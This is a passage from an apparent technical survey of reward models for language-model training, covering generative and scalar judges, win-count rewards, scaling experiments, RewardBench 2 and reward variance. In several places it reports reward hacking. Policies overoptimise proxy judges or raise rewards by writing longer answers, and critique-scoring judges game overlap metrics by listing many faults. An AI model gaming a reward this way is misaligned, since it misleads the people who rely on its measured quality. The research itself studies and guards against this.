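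If the model answers immediately, this is very close to a scalar reward model. Subtracting one log-probability from the other cancels their normalising term and leaves the difference between the last layer's weights for the two tokens, multiplied by the final hidden state $h$:

$$r = (w_{\text{Yes}} - w_{\text{No}})^\top h$$

This is an ordinary linear reward head, except that $h$ depends on the principle as well as the answer.

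The training data came from people's written feedback on model answers. A language model extracted about 1.2 million judgements from this feedback, such as "code readability: no", each with a supporting passage. The researchers kept a judgement only if all the annotators of that answer had raised a similar principle, which left about 33,000 distinct examples covering 1,414 principles.

The researchers trained two versions: a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that answers with a single token, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasons before answering. In the table, JudgeBench consists mostly of questions with correct answers, while PrincipleBench, which they created, also covers qualities such as clarity and repetition.

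| Reward model | Time per task | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | under 0.1 s | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| One token, with principle | under 0.1 s | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| Reasoning, with principle | over 10 s | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

With reasoning, models judged correctness better but scored lower on PrincipleBench, below even the Bradley-Terry model. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason about mathematics and code give too much weight to correctness. The models' different backbones could also contribute to the lower scores. The one-token model's advantage depends partly on choosing a suitable principle for each category of the benchmark. When "accuracy of information" was the principle for every category, its JudgeBench score fell from 76.3 to 70.9.

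The researchers also trained a Qwen3 policy with GRPO, using the reasoning version as the reward model. They gave the reward model a principle for each prompt but didn't show these principles to the policy. The policy's score on Arena-Hard v2 rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 for a policy trained with the Bradley-Terry model. The two reward models differ in both reasoning and the use of principles, so it isn't clear which led to the higher score.

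### Turning verdicts into rewards

A policy can be trained on scores from 1 to 10 or on the output of the Yes-minus-No formula, because both are numbers. A verdict that A is better than B only ranks two answers, while GRPO needs a numerical reward for each answer in a group. One solution is to compare every answer with a reference answer and use the probability of the verdict token, such as 0.62, as the reward.

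Written reasoning spoils this. The probability that the judge prefers A is an average over all the judgements $j$ it might write:

$$P(A) = \sum_j P(j)\, P(A \mid j)$$

Suppose a reward model comparing responses A and B would argue for A 62% of the time. Once it has written that A is better, the probability that the next letter is A is perhaps 0.99. If it has argued for B, that probability is about 0.01. The uncertainty is in which argument the model writes, but the reward uses only the last letter of one judgement. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, call this probability collapse.

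GRPO makes the problem worse because it divides by the spread of the rewards in each group. Rewards of 0.999, 0.998 and 0.997 therefore have the same effect on the policy as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, although the differences among the first three are probably meaningless.

The RRC method ignores these probabilities and counts wins. In its first version, the judge compares every pair of the $m$ answers in a group, and each win is worth a fixed amount $\alpha$:

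$$r(x, y_i) = \alpha \times \text{number of answers that } y_i \text{ beats}$$

With four stories and $\alpha = 0.1$, a consistent ranking gives rewards of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. In the second version, the judge compares each answer with $n$ anchors, which are answers from a fixed reference policy. The reward is the number of anchors the answer beats.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that win counts reflect how much better one answer is than another. This is only partly true of the first version. If three stories are excellent and one is terrible, a consistent judge comparing them with each other still gives them three, two, one and no wins, with equal gaps between them. Anchors can reflect the difference in quality better, since the three good stories might beat six, six and five of eight anchors while the bad one beats none. But a policy that improves enough to beat every anchor would get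 the same reward for all its answers and learn nothing from them.

Like people's preferences, verdicts can also form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The first version can deal with this by judging each pair several times and looking for the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. This raised results on AlpacaEval 2 by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter judge and by 1.9 points with an 8-billion-parameter one.

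To compare the methods, the researchers trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same 40,500 preferences and used each to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. The table shows results for 8-billion-parameter reward models and a policy that reasons before answering. The number of reward model calls is based on eight answers per prompt and eight anchors.

| Source of the reward | Calls per prompt | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
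|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Scalar model | 8 | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Verdict probability, with reasoning | 8 | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Verdict probability, no reasoning | 8 | 35.1 | 8.0 | 50.1 | 43.6 |
| Wins within the group | 28 | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Wins over anchors | 64 | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| Wins over anchors, eight votes each | 512 | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

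The generative model was only slightly better than the scalar one with verdict probabilities, and the version with reasoning was worse on two of the four benchmarks. It led on all four with win counts. The pattern was similar for a Qwen policy trained with smaller reward models, which scored 27.8 on AlpacaEval 2 with the scalar model, 30.9 with verdict probabilities and 34.5 with anchors.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing out a judgement. The generative model was also trained on people's written explanations, while the scalar model was trained only on their choices. The scalar model's scores went into GRPO directly, so converting them to ranks first would show how much of the gain comes from ranking alone. The ranking methods also made several times as many calls.

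Anchors increased the number of comparisons in this experiment, although Wang, Zhu and colleagues present them as a way to reduce it. Comparing all pairs of $m$ answers takes $m(m-1)/2$ calls, which is 28 for eight answers. Comparing each answer with $n$ anchors takes $mn$ calls, which is 64 for eight answers and eight anchors. Anchors save calls only when $n$ is less than $(m-1)/2$, so eight answers can have at most three anchors.

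### Latency and the order of the answers

Each of these calls is also slow. Wang, Zeng and colleagues measured a more than hundredfold difference in speed between one-token and reasoning models. Mix-GRM writes 731 tokens per judgement on average, so 64 comparisons of that length would take about 47,000 tokens for a single prompt. Chen and colleagues point out that a policy can write its next batch of answers while the reward model judges the last one. If each stage takes ten seconds, the cycle then takes ten seconds instead of twenty. Sampling several judgements in parallel also saves time, but neither measure reduces the total computation. Liu, Wang and colleagues say that this inefficiency hinders the use of generative reward models in large-scale reinforcement learning.

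Like the pairwise preference models described earlier, a judge that reads two answers together can be sensitive to their order. On JudgeBench, Wang, Zeng and colleagues found that RewardAnything, an 8-billion-parameter generative model, was right 77.1% of the time when the better answer came first and 65.1% when it came second. It was right in both orders on 62.6% of pairs. It therefore chose whichever answer came first on 14.5% of pairs and whichever came second on 2.5%. RRC assigns positions at random, which turns a constant bias into noise. RLBFF avoids the problem by scoring answers one at a time.

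### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

RM-R1 rejected the first answer about sickle-cell disease partly on the grounds that vision loss is not a typical symptom. But the disease can damage the retina and is a recognised cause of vision loss. Training would still have given this judgement the full reward, because the verdict matched the label.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) measured how often this happens by comparing models' critiques with those of human annotators. It reports that 20% to 30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, though some models did worse. The share was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1. A flawed critique could be factually wrong or raise a trivial point while missing the main fault. The figures are approximate because Gemini 2.5 Pro did the comparison,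 and a valid reason that the annotators hadn't mentioned could count as a flaw.

When there are only two possible verdicts, some correct ones can be expected to come with invalid reasoning. Suppose a judge finds the real difference between two answers in 60% of cases and guesses at random in the rest. It will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses. In mathematics, where guessing the final answer is much harder, the researchers rarely found correct results with invalid reasoning.

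Their remedy adds a bonus for giving good reasons. A wrong verdict earns 0, a correct one earns 1, and a correct one whose main points sufficiently match a human critique earns $1 + \lambda$. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters became more accurate with this reward than with one based on the verdict alone, starting about 70 steps into training. Because human critiques are expensive, the researchers also trained a scalar model to predict the reward for pairs without them, and its predictions worked about as well.

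Having another language model check the critiques without human help was much less reliable. On 49 examples the researchers had labelled, GPT-5 mini identified sound critiques correctly 49% of the time on its own and 86% of the time when it could compare them with a human critique. Rewarding a critique for the share of the annotator's points it covered tended to cause reward hacking, because a judge can raise that share by listing as many faults as possible. The researchers therefore used a similarity measure that also penalises points the annotator didn't make.

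## How size and data change a reward model

Developers can try to improve a reward model by choosing a larger backbone or collecting more preference data. Most of the reward models compared so far differ in both, so their scores don't show which matters more. Experiments that change only one of the two give clearer evidence.

### The 2022 overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues ran experiments of this kind in 2022, using the gold-reward design described earlier. Their proxy reward models were GPT-3 models with a scalar head, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

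If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these two formulas fit the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta$ when $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 after 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples per prompt, and falls back to zero at 25 nats. Halving $\beta$ doubles the peak to 2.5 and moves it to 25 nats, far beyond what sampling can reach.

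Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start of optimization, where it implies an infinitely steep rise in reward.

Larger proxies gave a higher peak. With 90,000 training comparisons and a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, both best-of-n coefficients changed roughly logarithmically with proxy size. In reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ fitted every size, and only $\beta$ fell as the proxies grew. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mainly to errors on answers unlike the training data, so they interpret the decrease as greater robustness.

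More data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, though $\alpha$ and $\beta$ followed less regular trends. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Repeating the same data made little difference. After one pass over 2,000 comparisons, the average validation loss was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes lowered it only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

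Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. But the two policies reached peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence and had similar gaps between proxy and gold reward. The researchers tested only these two sizes.

They also used the formula to estimate the value of collecting new comparisons during training. If a run covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and the coefficients stay the same, the total gold reward is

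$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

The last term is the benefit of the extra rounds. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and it must fail for very large $k$, because the formula doesn't hold at short distances.

Preference accuracy shows similar diminishing returns. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, fitted accuracy on helpfulness data with $P$ parameters and $D$ comparisons as

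$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{8 \times 10^4}$$

With natural logarithms, ten times as many parameters add 1.6 percentage points to accuracy, and ten times as much data adds 3.5. On a summarisation dataset, accuracy instead changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion.

### How much data a KL budget needs

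Gao and colleagues did not settle how the gold reward depends on the amount of data. In September 2026, three MIT researchers proposed an answer in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget in nats.

The argument treats the gold reward of each possible answer as a draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average, and picking it costs about $\log n$ nats, so a budget of $K$ nats buys a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data sets a similar limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and contain no information about any others, so the gain can't exceed that from picking the best of those $2M$. If only a share $p$ of all answers is relevant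 to a given prompt, the two limits together are

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The researchers also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons comes within a constant factor of this limit, even with noisy labels.

When data is the limit, extra comparisons improve performance slowly. Performance grows with the square root of $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, so going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises it by about 12%, and the next tenfold increase adds about 10%. The first increase also raises the useful KL budget from 9.2 to 11.5 nats, and a larger budget brings no further gain. Performance does not decline in the theory as it does in Gao and colleagues' curves, because the theory assumes that the reward model makes the best possible use of its data.

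A 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model from Nvidia supplied the gold reward, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them into 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then used each proxy to select among up to 8,192 answers to new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward it reached.

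For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and selection method, it explained between 94.7% and 99.2%. The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ specifically. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% in the first case and fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the smallest proxy learned from noisy labels. With clean labels, statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies.

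The 12% figure is also less certain than it appears from the fits. It assumes that $a$ is zero, but the fitted curves allow any starting level. Also, 8,192 samples correspond to a KL budget of only 8 nats. If every answer in the data were relevant to every prompt ($p = 1$), the limit would stop rising at about 1,500 comparisons, yet the measured gains continued up to 300,000. One explanation is that $p$ is much smaller. With $p = 0.01$, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the limit by about 20%.

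The researchers increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest training set therefore had two prompts and allowed only one weight update, so the results combine the effects of more comparisons, more varied prompts and longer training. The researchers selected among sampled answers or reweighted them to imitate the ideal KL-penalised policy, rather than training any policies.

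### Generative judges of different sizes

In October 2026, Raychev and colleagues used creative writing to study how size affects generative reward models. Their gold model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story had more votes. It matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to relabel about 21,800 other pairs and trained judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the new labels.

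An answer-only judge and a thinking judge were trained at each size. The answer-only judge learned by supervised fine-tuning to output the letter of the better story. The thinking judge wrote out its reasoning first and was trained with GRPO, which rewarded correct verdicts. Thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often than answer-only judges at every size. A 4-billion-parameter thinking judge scored 60.0% before training, 64.7% after imitating the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model, and 83.2% after GRPO.

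The judges then labelled pairs of stories for online DPO. The gold model compared snapshots of the policies, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

With a 4-billion-parameter policy and trained judges of the same size, the answer-only judge produced the better policy despite its lower accuracy. That policy peaked at 961 Elo, compared with 803 for the policy trained with the thinking judge. Between steps 320 and 460, the second policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501 while its rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, a clear case of overoptimisation. At step 460, it was behind a policy trained with an untrained thinking judge, which was rated 542. Ten steps earlier, it had been ahead of that policy by 577 to 414, so a comparison at a single step is unreliable.

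The next table covers every setting in which the researchers tested both kinds of judge. Its values come from a separate set of comparisons with its own Elo scale, so they can't be combined with those above.

| Policy (billions) | Judge (billions) | Answer-only lead in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 | 4 | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 41 | −32 to 104 |
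| 4 | 1.7 | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 | 4 | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 | 8 | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 | 14 | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 | 4 | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only judges led in seven of the eight settings, and five of the intervals exclude zero. The intervals reflect only uncertainty in the recorded matches. Each judge was trained once per setting, so the intervals don't show how much a second run would differ.

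Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, peak Elo rose from 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge to 1,549 with 8 billion and 1,719 with 14 billion. Gains were less steady with thinking judges, where the peak fell from 1,507 at 8 billion to 1,451 at 14 billion. In a fit to all 16 runs, each doubling of judge size is associated with a gain of 136 Elo for answer-only judges and 116 for thinking judges, and each doubling of policy size with gains of 176 and 119, respectively. These estimates are rough because the fit has six coefficients and only 16 runs.

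Larger policies also overoptimised sooner under the 4-billion-parameter thinking judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, while the two smaller policies were still close to their best at the end of training. Gao and colleagues found that policies of different sizes peaked at similar points, but they measured KL divergence rather than training steps, so the two results don't conflict.

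Training the judge for longer didn't always produce a better policy. A 4-billion-parameter thinking judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 79.2% over 250 steps and reached 82.3% by step 300, but the step-250 checkpoint trained a better policy than the step-300 checkpoint.

These results are hard to generalise because the gold model is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model and may share biases with the answer-only judges. When a much larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from the best snapshots, it chose the answer-only side in 42, which is inconclusive. Writing with high Elo could also be repetitive. With 4-billion-parameter models, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only snapshot had the same opening line. The two kinds of judge also differ in training method as well as format, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning itself does harm.

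### Scalar and generative models as they grow

In January 2026, Wang and colleagues compared scalar and generative reward models on seven benchmarks and concluded that generative models benefit more from size. The table gives average accuracy. "Critique reward" is their own model, trained with a bonus for matching human critiques, and RRM is another generative reward model.

| Reward model | 7–8 billion | 32 billion | 70 billion |
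|---|---|---|---|
| Best scalar model | 68.7% | – | 71.8% |
| Prompted generative model | 52.1% | 66.7% | – |
| RM-R1 | 57.6% | 70.4% | – |
| RRM | 59.0% | 70.1% | – |
| Critique reward | 64.8% | 73.0% | – |

Scalar models scored higher than the trained generative models at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but gained only 3.1 points when scaled to 70 billion. The generative models gained 8 to 13 points when scaled to 32 billion.

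Most of the generative models' gain from size came from the backbone. The prompted model, which had no reward training, improved by 14.6 points from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, more than any of the trained models. Reward training with critiques added 12.7 points at 7 billion parameters and 6.3 at 32 billion, while RM-R1's training added 5.5 and 3.7. RM-R1's gain from training therefore shrank with size on these tests, although Chen and colleagues had reported that it grew. A larger language model is better at working out which answer is right, and a generative reward model can use that ability even without training on preference labels.

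The scalar row is weaker evidence about the effect of size, because it compares models that different teams trained on different data. Both the 70-billion-parameter model and the smaller one might have done much better with better data.

### Skywork-Reward-V2 and the quality of data

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested how better data affects small scalar models. They collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and trained ordinary Bradley-Terry models with at most 8 billion parameters on a curated subset of 26 million.

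The curation had two stages. In the first, people checked labels with the help of search engines and language models. A retrieval system searched for unlabelled pairs similar to those the current reward model got wrong, and a group of language models labelled them using similar human-checked pairs as examples. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. The second stage, which involved no people, kept pairs whose labels agreed with reward models from the first stage and used language models to decide some of the remaining cases.

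The table shows the average score on seven benchmarks, which differ from those in the previous table.

| Scalar reward model | Parameters (billions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (2024), Llama | 8 | 69.1 |
| INF-ORM, Llama | 70 | 73.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 | 0.6 | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 | 1.7 | 75.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 | 4 | 77.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 | 8 | 79.3 |
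| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama | 1 | 72.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama | 3 | 77.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama | 8 | 85.8 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model beat INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter model about 40 times its size, although INF-ORM stayed ahead on two of the seven benchmarks. INF-ORM also represents large scalar models in Wang and colleagues' comparison, so its small lead in that comparison is not the limit of what scalar models can do.

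The closest comparison of data is between the two 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The newer one scored 16.7 points higher with the same backbone and the same kind of loss. An experimental version scored 88.6 with the 14 million discarded pairs added and their labels reversed, on the assumption that most of those labels had been wrong.

The number of pairs explains little of this. In an earlier 16-million-pair version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought almost no improvement, while an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs already beat INF-ORM. After eight rounds of the first stage, reward models scored 72.2 with the original data, about 74 with filtering by language models alone, and 83.0 with human guidance and corrected labels. The square-root law assumes that every extra comparison comes from the same source and is equally reliable, which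 isn't true of public preference data.

Larger models still scored higher when the data was the same. The Qwen3 models gained 8.4 points from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the Llama models gained 13.5 points from 1 to 8 billion. These gains are hard to reconcile with the idea that scalar models hardly benefit from size. The backbone also matters at a fixed size, since the two 8-billion-parameter V2 models differed by 6.5 points.

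The small V2 models and INF-ORM differ in size, but also in the number of training pairs, the accuracy of the labels, the variety of the prompts and the pretraining of the backbone, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size. Large language models also produced or checked many of the labels, so a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on this data benefits from the judgement of much larger models. Public benchmarks can also overstate the quality of a model trained on public data. On a private, human-labelled set, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with the labels 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o and 71.0% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

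### The same data at several sizes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of size from that of data over a much wider range. They trained scalar models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on the same 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. In each pair, the preferred answer was the one with more net votes.

Whether size helped depended on the test. On tests with planted errors or well-written but off-topic answers, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. On questions with a known correct answer, large models improved on more of the tests, while small models improved little or not at all. On tests of subjective preference, neither size nor data had a clear effect. The researchers suggest that some of those tests favor a particular style, such as longer answers, and that style affected their models'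 scores less as model size increased. An average over several benchmarks can therefore make size look more or less important, depending on which tests it includes.

They also varied the source of the data while keeping the model size and number of pairs fixed. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 84.4 on RewardBench when trained on 800,000 pairs from StackExchange, 77.0 when the pairs came from Reddit, and 69.0 when they came from Quora.

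Policy training gives some further evidence that size matters. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters for training the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest gave the best results on Arena-Hard after a correction for style, and about 3% higher accuracy than the smallest on a mathematics competition. With the smallest, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. On code, the size of the reward model made less than 1% difference. In *CodeScaler* (2026), which covers reward models built for code, larger reward models did produce better policies. Those trained with reward models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters averaged 35.4, 37.2 and 38.6 on code benchmarks. But even the smallest beat an older 7-billion-parameter code reward model, which gave 33.2.

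Better data also made up for smaller size in Skywork-Reward-V2's policy tests. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 8B policy that averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning from that starting point lowered the average to 31.6 with the 2024 Skywork reward model and raised it to 34.4 with a 27-billion-parameter model from the same series. With the V2 reward models, the average rose to 38.2 at 4 billion parameters and 40.9 at 8 billion.

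## Whether a better reward model gives a better policy

Developers normally choose a reward model by its benchmark accuracy, so it matters how well that accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy. Skywork-Reward-V2's higher benchmark scores were associated with better policies, but training with the more accurate thinking judges of Raychev and colleagues usually produced worse ones.

### How RewardBench 2 works

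A benchmark overstates how good a reward model is if developers trained or tuned the model on similar material. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses new prompts to avoid this. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, and none of the prompts overlaps with twenty widely used evaluations. In five of the six domains, the reward model scores one good answer and three bad ones, and succeeds only if it scores the good one highest, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A model that scores the good answer above a single bad one 90% of the time would score it above all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

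| Domain | Prompts | Difference between good and bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The bad answers contain factual errors, some of them planted |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Only the good answer obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Mathematics | 183 | Only the good answer reaches the right result |
| Safety | 450 | The good answer declines a request and the bad ones comply |
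| Focus | 495 | The bad answers respond to a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | Several answers are right, such as the colours of the rainbow |

The Ties score depends partly on whether every right answer beats every wrong one, and partly on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. If "red" and "green" were both right, a reward model that scored "red" far higher would teach a policy to name only red. A weakness of the Safety domain is that a reward model could do very well on it by always favouring refusals. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, and is typically about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench.

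### Leading scores in 2026

Some of the highest published scores come from designs that have little in common. Skywork-Reward-V2, an ordinary scalar model with 8 billion parameters, scores 84.1. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reaches 85.1 without training a reward model. Before policy training starts, GPT-5 writes a weighted list of criteria for each prompt, and another model writes small programs to check things like word limits. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model then marks each criterion as met, partly met or unmet, and separately gives the answer an overall mark out of ten. For example, a story with 0.8 on the criteria, 1 on the word limit and 7 out of 10 overall gets (0.8 + 1 + 0.7)/3, or 0.83. The same Qwen model judging alone scored 80.0.

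| Reward model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Criteria, programs and overall mark | 79.5 | 71.0 | 88.1 | 92.2 | 82.7 | 97.3 | 85.1 |

*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model a folder of instructions, checklists and checking tools, and the model opens only what it needs for each prompt. This raised its score from 81.1 to 85.0, and to 86.0 when the folder also held material specific to each prompt, such as a reference answer. Pasting the general resources directly into the prompt lowered the score to 77.7.

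These averages have a standard error of about 1 point because some domains are small, so they can't be used to rank the three designs. The averages also don't show specific weaknesses. On IF-RewardBench, which tests whether a model can rank answers by how well they follow instructions, the Skywork model's rankings had an average correlation of 0.13 with the correct ones, compared with 0.52 for Skill-RM.

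The policy results for the two newer designs are encouraging, but they are little help in judging which is better. The average scores of four policies on five benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points after training with Weng and colleagues' reward. A policy trained with Skill-RM averaged 45.9 on three instruction-following benchmarks, compared with 44.7 for one trained on the same prompts with an earlier method.

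### From benchmark scores to best-of-n and PPO

Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models that score higher on RewardBench 2 give better policies. For best-of-n, a Tülu 3 8B model trained only to imitate good answers generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks. The researchers then used each of 113 reward models to select the best answer to each prompt. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of its selections. Among the RewardBench 2 domains, Factuality was the best single predictor of that quality.

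Malik and colleagues also trained the same Tülu model by PPO with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. A version trained by DPO on the same preference data as many of the reward models had reached 60.3. Very weak reward models gave poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all brought the policy to about the DPO level. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good PPO results. They used the best checkpoint of each run, which hides any later decline from overoptimisation.

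Some of the highest-scoring reward models did noticeably worse than this. They were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy came from the Tülu line. The two lines share a pretrained model and differ only in their later training, yet the mismatch lowered the results. Training the reward model only on Skywork's preference pairs, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO, also lowered them. Weakening the KL penalty didn't close the gap. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a leading reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished one. The experiment included only reward models that share the policy's tokenizer, so it doesn't cover, for example, a Qwen reward model with a Llama policy.

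The benchmark probably predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results because the benchmark and best-of-n both involve picking the best of a few finished answers, where only the ranking matters. PPO also uses the size of the scores, and the answers change during training. Ma and colleagues report that their personalised benchmark predicts both best-of-n and PPO results better than other benchmarks do, but this finding concerns individual users' preferences.

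### Reward variance and learning speed

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be a slow teacher. Suppose a policy writes three versions of the bear story equally often and, very rarely, a page of random letters. Two reward models score them as follows:

| Answer | Share of the policy's answers | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Story B | 33% | 0.70 | 0.98 |
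| Story C | 33% | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| Random letters | 1% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two models give identical rankings, and both score from 0 to 1, so neither uses a larger scale. But model 2 uses almost the whole scale to separate stories from gibberish, which the policy hardly ever writes.

In the simplest case, each answer $y$ has its own adjustable logit $z_y$ (the number that the policy turns into a probability), and there is no KL penalty. Training then changes the logit at the rate

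$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. The averages are 0.69 and 0.97, so story A's logit rises at a rate of 0.33 × 0.31 = 0.10 with model 1 and 0.33 × 0.03 = 0.01 with model 2. The policy learns to prefer the best story about ten times more slowly from model 2, at least at first. Best-of-n would pick story A with either model.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Their bound depends on the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers (0.064 for model 1 and 0.010 for model 2). The time needed to raise the gold reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so an eightfold drop in variance doubles the minimum time. The actual slowdown can be much larger. They also prove that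 training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every comparison wrong, if the inaccurate one scores a single good answer far above the rest.

The experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, RLOO, and ArmoRM as the gold reward. Five ordinary reward models ranked pairs of the policy's own answers correctly 59% to 66% of the time, and their scores had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. A sixth gave the same rankings as ArmoRM but compressed the scores, which reduced the variance to 0.11. Training on it raised the gold reward more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the ordinary models raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold reward under the ordinary models levelled off earlier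 and could decline.

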